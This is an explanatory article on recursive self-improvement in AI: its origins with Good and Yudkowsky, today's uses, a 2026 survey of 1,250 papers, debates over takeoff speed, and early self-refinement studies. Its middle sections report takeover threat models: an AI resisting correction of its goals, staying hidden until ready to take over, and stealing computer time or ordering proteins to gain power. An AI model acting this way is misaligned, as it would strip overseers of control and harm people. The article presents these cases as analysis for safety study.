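# What "recursive self-improvement" means now, and why the differences matter

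## What the phrase first meant and what it is used for today

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system helps improve AI, and the improved AI then helps with the next round. The British statistician I. J. Good described the idea in the late 1950s, and the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it its present name in the 2000s. For decades the phrase referred to a hypothetical machine that redesigns its own mind and so gets better at redesigning it. Researchers and companies now also use it for a wide range of existing systems. Some surveys include both chatbots that correct their own drafts and groups of AI agents that run experiments for the next generation of models. Much of the confusion comes from the word "self", which can refer to an answer, a running program, the numbers a model learns in training or a company's whole research effort.

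### How a modern AI model is made

Today's leading AI systems build on language models, programs that take in text and predict what should follow it. A model contains a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, which determine how it behaves. Engineers choose the architecture, the pattern of calculations that uses the weights, but nobody sets the weights by hand. They start out random, and *training* adjusts them. The training program gives the model a passage of text, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. In later stages, developers give the model tasks, score its attempts, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

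After that, the weights usually stay fixed. A user who corrects a chatbot's mistake changes only the text the model is given. The correction is lost in a new conversation unless other software has stored it.

That other software belongs to the *scaffold*: the prompts, tools, memory and code around a model that turn it into an agent, a system that can act, look at the result and act again. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey discussed at length below, calls it the harness. Under the survey's definition, a model is an agent when it runs inside a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once. A scaffold consists of ordinary text and code, so an agent with permission to edit files can read and change it. The model's weights are billions of numbers, which neither people nor models can read like a page of instructions.

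The last piece is the *evaluator*, which determines whether a change is an improvement. It may be a test suite that runs a program, a proof checker, a second model trained to give scores, or a person. Chen and colleagues use "verifier" only for evaluators that come with a guarantee, such as a proof checker, and call the rest "judges". They also include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement, because "better" has no meaning without a way to measure it.

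### Feedback loops, and when they compound

In a feedback loop, the output of a process becomes part of its input. Some loops dampen change, as a thermostat does, while others amplify it, as compound interest does.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, write the AI version down as a short formula. They describe the system in round *t* as a pair, Aₜ = (Mₜ, Hₜ), where M stands for the models with their weights and H for the scaffold. One round of improvement then has the form

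Aₜ₊₁ = R(Aₜ, F(P(Aₜ))).

P uses the current system to build a candidate, F assesses it and attaches feedback, and R selects what to keep. Suppose a travel-booking agent keeps booking connections that travelers miss because it ignores time zones. It adds a line about time zones to its own instruction file (P). A test program reruns twenty old bookings with the new file (F). If more of them succeed than before, the new file replaces the old one (R) and the next round starts from it. Zhou and colleagues call this RSI when the system modifies itself, retains the change, and uses the changed version both for later tasks and for later self-modifications.

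The formula does not guarantee that the gains grow. The travel agent has become better at booking flights, but not obviously better at writing instructions for itself. Gains *compound* only if each improvement raises the rate of later improvement. If a system starts at 100 and gains 10 points a round, it reaches 300 after twenty rounds. If it instead gains 10 per cent of its current level each round, it reaches about 673, and the gap keeps widening. A loop that runs many times can therefore look recursive on a diagram and still produce gains that stay the same size or shrink.

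### From Good's machine to Bostrom's

The idea is older than the phrase. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture given at an IBM laboratory, is mostly about artificial neurons and discusses the long-range future only near the end. Good said that once a good enough machine exists, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can put it "to work designing an even better machine". He thought an "explosion" would then clearly occur, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology.

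Two other passages in the lecture come closer to today's vocabulary, although Good did not connect them with the explosion. In the first, he says that an organisation learns if it modifies its procedure for reaching an aim, in the light of experience, in a way that tends to improve the procedure. The method for making these modifications is itself a procedure, "of type II", and Good called improving that method "learning of type II". He was describing improvement of the improver six decades before anyone tried it on a language model. In the second passage, he imagines an automaton that could "reward" itself, with no outside response, whenever it found a better way of classifying its experiences. Good saw that the machine would need a way to recognise that its classification had improved, which is the evaluator problem that persists today. He noted that a programmer can write down a criterion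 for points that fall into neat clusters, but that this is not easy for more general material.

Good's better-known statement came in a 1965 article. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) opens its collection of definitions with the article's central lines. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of quotations from him.

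In Cunningham's chronology, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) first appears in Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which he wrote in 2002 and published in a book in 2007. The paper uses the phrase to describe a "seed AI", an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky treated RSI as a consequence that would appear only after the system had gained general intelligence and a considerable understanding of its own design. In the early stages, human programmers would do most of the work.

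The distinction between weak and strong self-improvement set recursive self-improvement apart from ordinary progress. Any process of improvement can be divided into an improver and the material it works on. Human culture improves itself weakly, because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge but the improver, the human brain, stays roughly constant. In strong self-improvement, better material makes the improver itself more intelligent. Yudkowsky (2006), in the mailing list message *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, defended the distinction against the researcher Eric Baum, who saw no real difference between the two. Baum held that language, the axiomatic method and other cultural inventions change thought itself rather than just adding to a fixed brain. Yudkowsky replied that "the further down you reach, the more power", and that nobody can think their neurons into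 running a million times faster or think their mind onto a hundred times as much brain.

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the matter with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog, and Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The posts gave a more specific picture of an AI that rewrites the program it is running on. One of them, dated 1 December 2008, is titled "Recursive Self-Improvement". According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post from a later group rereading, a process that can make significant progress in developing other processes should, once turned on itself, either "flatline" or "FOOM", Yudkowsky's word for a sudden runaway. Yudkowsky thought progress at anything like a human pace was the least likely outcome.

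By 2014 the phrase had merged with Good's older idea. In *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a wide audience, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that "an early version of the AI could design an improved version of itself". He called the repetition of this step recursive self-improvement, and thought it might continue long enough to produce an intelligence explosion. Most terms in Cunningham's collection appear only once, but later authors adopted this one and a few others.

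### Was the original meaning narrow?

In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen objects that people now use RSI for any case of AI automating AI research and development, as in OpenAI's stated goal of RSI. Yudkowsky used the term in 2008 for a single running AI that improves itself by "rewriting your own source code in RAM", that is, in the computer's working memory. Lermen also quotes Yudkowsky's description of the decisive moment, when the AI's "metacognitive level" merges completely with its "object level", so that the process that designs the thinking and the process that does the thinking become the same. Lermen's example is a model that notices its working memory is too small for research and edits it. By contrast, a present-day AI doing AI research is looking at a black box, whether it studies itself or another model. Lermen thinks this difference changes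 how fast and how safely things would go.

Authors who use the phrase broadly also draw on Good. Zhou and colleagues tie their definition to his remark about the last invention, and Chen and colleagues open their survey with the intelligence explosion. If Good's machine is the standard, AI agents that design and train the next model are close to the original idea, because he wrote of a machine designing better machines. Neither the lecture passage nor the famous lines of 1965 mention a machine that edits itself while running.

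Some of the texts support the narrow reading. Lermen's quotations from 2008 plainly describe a system working on its own running program. The seed AI entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, describes an AI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. In a 2007 talk in Cunningham's collection, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro defines a self-improving AI as a system that understands its own behaviour and can change itself.

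Other passages fit Lermen's reading less well. Yudkowsky's 2002 list has "self-modification" and "recursive self-improvement" as separate items, which would be odd if they meant the same thing. In a 2006 mailing-list message, he summed up Good's idea as "The AI improves itself", so he saw no great difference between Good's machines and his own. He added that hardware improvements alone, which don't involve rewriting source code, would be enough for an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's sentence is ambiguous, because an AI that designs "an improved version of itself" might replace itself with the new version or build it as a separate system. And the wiki definition that Lermen cites for RSI, making improvements to one's own ability to make self-improvements, concerns the rate of progress, not whether the system achieves it by editing its code, retraining its weights or building a successor.

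Lermen has a good case about what the person who coined the phrase had in mind in 2008, but a weaker one about the idea, which Good had put forward in its broad form more than forty years before the phrase appeared. In all the old texts, a round of improvement produces a better improver, which is a different condition from the one Lermen stresses. Automated AI research could meet that condition, but a chatbot that tidies up a paragraph does not.

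The LessWrong wiki's page on RSI still gives the early view that neural networks are among the architectures that "would have a harder time self-improving", because nobody designed them for the purpose. Today's language models are neural networks, which may be why so much of the present work focuses on scaffolds, training data and successor models rather than on editing a model's weights directly.

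### Four present uses

In *output revision*, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer while its weights stay fixed. For example, someone asks a chatbot for a cover letter, tells it to look for weak spots in the draft, and gets a second version that addresses them. This improves the letter but not the model, which will write equally weak first drafts in future.

*Training on self-generated data* changes the model's weights. For example, developers give a model thousands of school math problems and have it write several solutions to each. A program checks the solutions against an answer key that the model didn't produce and discards those with the wrong final answer. The developers then train the model on the rest, and it solves more problems on the first attempt.

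*Self-modification* means that a system changes its own scaffold, weights or architecture. For example, a coding assistant that fails a task because it didn't run the tests might add "always run the tests before finishing" to the instructions file it loads at the start of each job. Of the phrase's current meanings, self-modification is the closest to what Yudkowsky described in 2008, though the assistant in this example edits its instructions and not its neural network.

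In *automated AI research*, AI systems do the work of building other, usually later, AI systems. This use of the phrase is the closest to what Good described. For example, an engineer at an AI company might ask a group of agents in the evening to test thirty small changes to the recipe for the next model, and find a ranked table of results in the morning. The agents themselves have not changed. If the company adopts their best idea, it improves a *successor*, a later model that they helped to build.

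The four names distinguish what most systems do, but they sometimes overlap. An agent that fine-tunes its own weights on its own answers is both modifying itself and training on self-generated data, and an agent that researches better scaffolds may install the result in itself.

### A map of 1,250 papers

The most systematic attempt to sort this literature is a July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues. They collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 because they thought the terms "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" made projects with very different ambitions sound alike. They place each method on two axes.

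One axis is what the system improves, which can be its behaviour during use, its weights through a training phase, its evaluator, or the research process. Another group contains papers on theory, limits and safety.

| Category in Chen and colleagues | Papers | Posted in 2026 | Corresponding use here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment-time self-evolution | 393 | 74% | Output revision, and most self-modification |
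| Training-time self-iteration | 340 | 69% | Training on self-generated data |
| Self-evaluation | 318 | 82% | None of its own; concerns the evaluator in all four |
| Auto Research | 139 | 76% | Automated AI research |
| Foundations, limits and safety | 60 | 57% | None |

The match is loosest in the top row. Chen and colleagues group methods by when the improvement happens, so the row includes both revising an answer and rewriting the system's own scaffold, which both happen during use. But revising an answer leaves the system unchanged, while changes to the scaffold accumulate, as Chen and colleagues stress. The 393 papers therefore do not measure how much work goes into self-modification. The row also includes test-time training, in which a system updates its weights during use, sometimes for a single query. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this falls between their first two categories.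 Under the names used here, it is self-modification, and often training on self-generated data as well.

The other axis is who validates each change. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human *on* the loop, a test suite, proof checker or scoring model evaluates changes automatically, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to release. In a *closed loop*, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers fall in the middle group, which is broad. An experiment can run through many rounds overnight with nobody watching and still belong there, provided that people check the results before anything depends on them.

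The survey's central distinction, which applies across this grid, is between *bounded self-refinement* and *open-ended RSI*. In the bounded kind, an evaluator outside the system judges every change by a standard that stays the same. Such improvement tends to converge, and people can measure its progress. Open-ended RSI changes both the system and the criteria or mechanism for improving it, with no fixed external standard. Almost everything in the survey is bounded. The cell that matters most for open-ended RSI, a closed loop that rewrites its own definition of "better", is nearly empty.

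Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded from open-ended self-improvement by whether the standard for judging improvement stays fixed. The distinction is useful, but it differs from Good and Yudkowsky's, which was about whether each round produces a better improver. A system that rewrote its own standards every hour would count as open-ended even if it made no overall progress. A system could also get steadily faster at improving itself and still count as bounded, as long as a fixed test suite judged every step, so "bounded" should not be read as "slow" or "harmless".

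The counts need similar care. Chen and colleagues call their corpus a sample, not a census. Their first search found 871 papers, with caps on each query that favour busy and recent topics. A second search added 379 on self-evaluation, test-time training and self-play without outside data, which the first had covered thinly, so the large figure for self-evaluation is partly a result of this targeted search. Chen and colleagues estimate that about 54 of the added papers are peripheral, but the totals still include them. Keyword rules did most of the sorting, and one person made the corrections. Since 74 per cent of the papers date from 2026, hardly any have had time to gather citations, and Chen and colleagues treat the number of papers as evidence of where people are working, not of which work will last.

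Two gaps are more fundamental than sampling. First, the grid records each improvement separately, so a single system that improved its answers, then its evaluator, then its own research method would occupy three cells, with nothing to show that they were one continuous development. That sequence is close to what the early writers feared, and Chen and colleagues say they know of no measurement in the corpus that could capture it. Second, the leading AI companies are secretive, and outsiders can observe the work inside them only through what they publish, so the 139 papers on automated AI research are a poor guide to how much of it is happening.

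## The assumptions behind the classic warning

The classic warning is that an AI able to improve itself could escape human control quickly and permanently. It combines an argument about growth with an argument about goals. The growth argument is that machines that design better machines would become far more intelligent than people. The goals argument is that such machines would pursue whatever goals they happened to have and would resist attempts to change those goals. Either argument could be right without the other. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) points out that a sudden explosion of intelligence is not necessarily good or bad, because the result depends on the AI's goals.

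### From better machines to loss of control

Good saw this gap in 1965, when he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's reasoning as a series of premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is superintelligence, at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

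1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

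The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people first build AI. Programmers can improve almost any program, so a programmed AI would probably lead to a better one. But if people build AI by copying a human brain neuron by neuron, making the copy more exact doesn't make it smarter than the original. The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument, applied to each new machine in turn until the gains add up to superintelligence.

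Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expected in 2008 that the jump would take weeks or hours. In 2013 he argued that, at such speed, plans that rely on people noticing what an AI does and restraining it would probably fail in the long run, and that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI could largely determine the future.

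The goals argument concerns what those preferences would be. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even an AI with harmless goals could behave harmfully, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to model their own operation, improve themselves, protect their goals and acquire resources unless their designers deliberately counteracted these tendencies. Yudkowsky added that a highly capable mind can have almost any goal, and that human values are too complicated to reduce to an instruction like "just make humans happy". An AI with a badly specified goal could therefore harm people without malice, by using matter and energy that they need.

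Bostrom combined these ideas in *Superintelligence*. He wrote that the leading project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it take over the world.

The full warning therefore consists of four predictions: progress would be fast, it would surprise people, one project would gain a decisive lead, and the winning system would stay misaligned, meaning it would keep pursuing goals its makers did not intend.

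### What each assumption contributes

Six assumptions about the improving system support these predictions. No author lists all six, and some explicitly do without one or two.

| Assumption | What it does in the argument | What fails or weakens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge: the system understands its own workings | It can work out improvements, with little trial and error | Speed, and confidence that its goals survive a change |
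| Direct self-change: it edits the mind it is running | Each improvement takes effect at once | Extreme speed |
| No need for humans | Nobody slows the cycle down or has to approve a step | Speed and surprise |
| Fast cycles on existing hardware | Many rounds fit into the time people need to react | Speed, surprise and the decisive lead |
| Gains that outrun growing difficulty | Improvement continues and does not peter out | The explosion itself, and with it speed, surprise and the lead |
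| Goals kept through change | The final system wants what the first one wanted | Lasting misalignment in its classic form |

### Understanding a mind and rewriting it

In his 2007 talk *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro included both self-knowledge and direct self-change in his definition of a self-improving AI. He also said that any system that acts rationally will want to improve itself, and that his conclusions therefore apply to all AIs. But wanting to improve is different from being able to, as an early program called EURISKO illustrates.

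The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO around 1980. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and had rules for inventing and changing rules, which it could apply to themselves. For example, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". It designed a fleet that won a championship in the war game Traveller, although it had never played a human before. *Recursion, Magic* (Yudkowsky, 2008) calls it more recursive than either humans or natural selection. But its improvements led to too few further improvements, and it stalled even though Lenat stepped in to prune its rules. Yudkowsky attributes this to a lack of "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets a designer skip most of the search. EURISKO could change itself, but its changes were either blind or the product of some simple rule.

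Readers of another of Yudkowsky's posts, *Hard Takeoff* (2008), questioned whether an AI would ever have this insight into itself. One suspected that the program code of a working AI would be small and already well optimised, while the mind would consist of a huge number of learned coefficients and connections. That is a good description of today's language models. The reader argued that such an AI could tidy up its code but might be unable to reorganise its network, and that each improvement could make the network harder to understand. The reader accepted that the AI could still build a better AI, but thought it might not be able to do so by improving itself.

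Someone else replied that for an AI, "building a new AI" and "self-improving" are much the same, because it makes no difference whether the AI calls the better code "self". The reply is right about the growth argument, because Chalmers's premises mention only the creation of more intelligent systems. By 2013 Yudkowsky himself was using a very broad idea of self-improvement, which included an AI rewriting its own code, writing an entirely new AI, building a better chip factory or earning money to buy more computer time. Superintelligence is still possible without direct self-change, but each round takes as long as building and testing a successor. The same commenter added that it may also be harder to give an AI written from scratch the same goals.

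### People, hardware and the length of a cycle

How much a system gains in each round and how long a round takes are separate questions. Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates the first with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. Each neutron in the reactor leads to an average of *k* new neutrons, and the reaction keeps growing if *k* is above 1.

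In Fermi's reactor *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi shut the reaction down after 28 minutes, which he would not have had time to do if each round had given the same return but been much shorter.

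An AI can immediately make only the improvements that existing equipment allows. In Yudkowsky's scenario, it rewrites its software, or buys or steals time on more computers. By the time these options run out, it is clever enough to design useful proteins. It orders them from online laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses them to build molecular machinery and then much faster processors. If it had to wait for a new chip factory early on, an equally capable AI would improve much more slowly, giving rivals time to catch up and governments time to notice.

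Human involvement slows the cycle in a similar way. Yudkowsky expected a young AI to stall if left alone, so its programmers would have to keep improving it until its own improvements could lead to more. In 2013 he considered the possibility that an AI cannot contribute much until it can do real computer science, in which case people would have to do most of the work until then.

How much warning people get depends partly on where this threshold lies. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* argued that people might have years or decades of warning if the jump has to wait until the AI can rewrite an AI textbook, and that the rise will be gentler if developers add skills one by one. Another thought a capable AI could probably stay hidden until it was ready to take over. Yudkowsky's middle estimate in 2013 was that an explosion needs much more than an improved compiler but significantly less than a fast,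 versatile copy of the mathematician John von Neumann, though he admits that this rests mostly on ignorance. That level is well short of Good's ultraintelligent machine. An AI might be very good at computer science and still poor at manipulating people, so observers who waited for a machine that beats humans at everything could miss the start.

### A compiler that improves itself once

A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. An optimising compiler also makes the result run faster. Since a compiler is a program, it can compile its own code.

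Suppose an optimising compiler compiles itself and becomes 20 per cent faster. When it compiles itself again, it finishes sooner, but it applies the same optimisations to the same program and produces the same result, so it improves no further.

In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky also works through a more favourable case, in which the compiler has more possible optimisations than it has time to try. It searches until its time runs out and keeps whatever it has found. The first pass makes it 20 per cent faster, so it can search 20 per cent more in the same time. If the gain rises in proportion to the search, an assumption Yudkowsky calls unrealistic, the second pass makes it 24 per cent faster than the original. The third makes it 24.8 per cent faster and the fourth 24.96 per cent, but the speedup never exceeds 25 per cent.

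This compiler does use its improvements to improve itself further, but each percentage point of speed it gains brings only a fifth of a point in the next round, so the gains soon become negligible. To keep growing, it would need to gain at least one point for every point gained in the previous round. Yampolskiy (2015) gives a similar example with a steeper decline. The first pass brings perhaps 20 per cent and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes the compiler reaches a fixed point where it can no longer improve.

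In a later post, *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky compares the compiler to a man who buys a single bond. The man earns $100,000 a year, puts $10,000 into a bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. He has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but only once. To get compound growth, he would have to keep reinvesting a substantial share of the proceeds. Yudkowsky suggests testing for this by giving the process a sudden boost and seeing whether it then grows much faster.

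Yudkowsky applied the test to chip makers because another participant in the discussion had said that computer progress was already recursive, since engineers use computers to design computers. He asked what would happen if Intel's engineers suddenly received computers from ten years in the future, and guessed that the doubling time for computing power might fall from eighteen months to seventeen. One reader objected that modern chips are too complex to design on old machines, and Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many old machines together. Faster computers would matter far more if the engineers were simulated brains running on the chips, because then every part of their work would speed up.

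Hanson commented under the post that in some loops, each factor encourages the next but growth still does not accelerate. Yudkowsky agreed that closing a loop can even slow things down if the returns are poor. They disagreed about whether an AI working on AI would keep getting good enough returns.

### Does more intelligence bring more design ability?

Chalmers called his *proportionality thesis* the most crucial assumption in the argument. The thesis is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If it holds, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker can design a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than any its maker could have designed.

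Chalmers describes three ways the thesis might fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit. Returns might diminish, so that a 10 per cent increase in one generation leads to only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. Or intelligence might have little to do with design ability, so that a more intelligent system is no better at designing others.

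He replied that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, over perhaps a hundred steps, as long as those steps reach superintelligence. The argument also doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. It needs some ability, perhaps programming, that helps a system create others with more of the same ability. But an explosion in programming ability matters to everyone else only if other abilities rise with it. The ability to do science might well rise too, but it is more doubtful that wisdom would.

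This usefully narrows the argument, but someone still has to show that that kind of system exists. Academics debating the argument mostly neglected the question. When Chalmers replied to 26 contributions to a journal symposium on his article, he said he was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis.

In 2013, Yudkowsky framed the problem as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He acknowledged the sceptical argument that, for most interesting problems in computer science, a steady gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, and the easy discoveries come first. An AI that put its gains back into improving itself would then soon get almost no further improvement. Bostrom allowed for the same possibility in *Superintelligence* with the term "recalcitrance", a system's resistance to further improvement. If recalcitrance rises faster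 than the effort put into improvement, progress slows.

Yudkowsky argues, mainly from human evolution, that improvements in intelligence do not become drastically harder to find. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" but thinks a more careful one leads to roughly the same conclusion. Even the careful version is about the brains of a single line of apes, and engineers working on software may face quite different obstacles.

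In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky defended his view that a self-improving AI would either level off or accelerate rapidly, because only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would produce anything in between. Readers asked how he could call the future unpredictable and still rule out a takeoff that lasts six months. He answered that people can doubt that an asteroid will pass through a small gap without knowing where it will go. The analogy works if the conditions for an intermediate takeoff are similarly narrow. Another reader pointed out that the growth rate in Yudkowsky's own equation can take any value, so someone has to estimate the rate before the equation can distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one.

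Faster growth alone would not prove the whole conclusion either. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a later philosophical critique, treats accelerating growth and a break in human history as separate parts of the claim, so a defender has to argue for both.

### One runaway project or a faster world

Hanson mainly objected to the idea that one project would pull far ahead of the rest. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he expected AI to advance through many inventions by many people. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the dispute, compares his view to the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. But he thought growth could become much faster. Cunningham quotes a 2008 article in which Hanson wrote that the world economy, then doubling about every 15 years, might come to double every week to month.

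Yudkowsky (2013), in a framing that is fair to Hanson, explains why the most advanced country does not pull further and further ahead, even though knowledge helps people gain more knowledge. Knowledge crosses borders, so poorer countries can easily import it. Human ancestors did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements could not spread to chimpanzees. By this reasoning, whether one AI project gains a decisive lead depends on how easily other projects can use its improvements.

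At one extreme, a few secretive projects build AIs so different that they cannot share code, and the first project to find the right method leaves the others behind. At the other, many projects build similar AIs and trade improvements, because selling an invention earns more than hiding it, so each AI gets most of its improvements from the others. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* explains why self-improvement could give one AI a compounding advantage over its rivals, but rapid self-improvement alone does not guarantee that advantage, according to the paper.

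Yudkowsky still leaned towards a single winner. He thought the returns might be so large that even a short head start would decide the winner. He imagined a case, which he considered too extreme to be plausible, in which a simple trick gives its discoverer superintelligence within five seconds, before any competitor is likely to find it. But he conceded that sharing had made chess programs improve faster, and that this and Hanson's argument had moved him significantly towards taking the scenario without a single winner seriously.

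In Hanson's scenario, no one gains a decisive lead, but people could still lose control. AIs could pass improved methods to each other, while people could not install them in their brains. Yudkowsky compares humans in such a world to a country that bars foreign investment by law and can stay poor while the rest of the world grows rich.

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano challenged the assumption that a takeoff would come as a surprise. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving itself, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, and that this one will already change the world. In the definition Cunningham quotes, a takeoff is "slow" if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be an upheaval.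 Its main advantage is that people could see it coming, but they would lose that warning if AI ability crossed some threshold suddenly, or if companies kept their intermediate systems secret.

### Why a system would keep its goals

Omohundro's argument starts with a system that has to choose. In a talk with the same title as his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagines a chess program whose owners also want it to play checkers. The program now has to decide which game to play and how much each matters. It can do this with a *utility function*, a rule that scores every possible outcome.

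If the system considers changing that function, it has to judge the change by its current one. Suppose its goal is to make paperclips. If it adopts a different goal, it will make fewer paperclips in the future, so the change is bad by its current standard. It will therefore refuse the change, and it has the same reason to stop anyone else from making it. An AI with good goals would also preserve them. Goal preservation becomes dangerous when the makers get the goals wrong at the start, because the AI will then resist having them corrected.

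Omohundro claimed this only for "almost all" systems and discussed exceptions. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) put the argument into mathematical form and looked for cases where it fails. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of changing itself and judges them by its current goals. An agent that judges them by the goals it will have later may switch to goals that are easier to satisfy.

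Even a system that wants to keep its goals may not know how. Yudkowsky (2013) thought people could design an AI that reliably keeps its preferences while it improves itself, but expected this to be difficult. One approach is to have the AI prove that each change is correct before making it. The AI would then need to understand itself better before it could start improving itself, and its makers could fall behind less careful competitors.

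Lermen argues that an AI that understands how its own preferences are encoded may be able to carry them through a rewrite, but one that builds successors it does not understand faces the same alignment problem as human developers. Each generation could then drift further from the original goals. The first system's good goals could be lost along with its mistaken ones, and nothing steers the drift towards what people want. Lermen expects people to eventually lose control by default in both cases.

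## A model that revises its own answers

Of the processes people now call recursive self-improvement, output revision is the least like a machine redesigning its own mind. The model writes an answer, criticises it, and rewrites it in response to the criticism, while its weights stay fixed. It repeats the last two steps until it reaches a set number of rounds, the answer passes a test, or it judges that nothing needs changing.

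*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) writes the cycle as a pair of equations. In slightly simplified form, with *x* for the task, *y* for a draft and *f* for the feedback, round *t* consists of

fₜ = M(x, yₜ₋₁, feedback prompt)

yₜ = M(x, yₜ₋₁, fₜ, rewriting prompt).

M is the model, including its weights. The draft and the feedback are numbered by round, but M is not, because the model stays the same in every round. In Zhou and colleagues' formula for RSI, the system itself is numbered by round.

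### One task from first draft to last

Suppose a librarian asks a model for a notice of exactly 60 words that contains "book drop" and "Monday". The first draft has 71 words, and a small program reports that it is 11 words too long. The model cuts a sentence, but the draft is now too short, at 58 words, and no longer contains "book drop". The program reports both faults. The third draft has 60 words and both phrases, so the program ends the loop.

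Within the session, each draft benefits from the earlier ones because the software gives them back to the model along with the reports. After the librarian closes the session, only the correct notice and perhaps a log of the conversation remain, so the model's first draft in the next session is just as likely to be too long.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models tasks of this kind and allowed up to eight rewrites. A program reported every remaining fault after each draft, so bad feedback could not explain a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 99.0 per cent, and the weakest model, the very small Qwen3 1.7B, in 17.4 per cent. These figures include first drafts that were already correct, so Jiang and colleagues also tested revision alone by giving pairs of small models identical drafts to fix.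 Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than the models it was paired with, so skill at revising is partly separate from skill at writing a first draft. In failed runs, the models often reproduced an earlier draft character for character.

### Early promise and a negative result

Madaan and colleagues introduced the standard version of the loop, Self-Refine, in 2023. The same model writes an answer, critiques it and revises it, with no extra training.

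*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a short-lived memory. An agent attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a model writes a short lesson about what went wrong. The agent reads the lesson before it tries again. In a text-based game about household chores, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over a series of trials. Without the lessons, it stopped improving after six or seven trials. On a standard programming test, Reflexion solved 91 per cent of the problems, and GPT-4 alone solved 80 per cent.

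In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one in the first place. They found that some of the reported gains, including Reflexion's on question answering, depended on software that knew the correct answers and stopped the loop as soon as the model was right, so revision could never make a right answer wrong. They then ran the loop with and without using the correct answers to decide when to stop.

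| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping once correct | Revised twice with no outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school math problems | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |

GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the math problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning.

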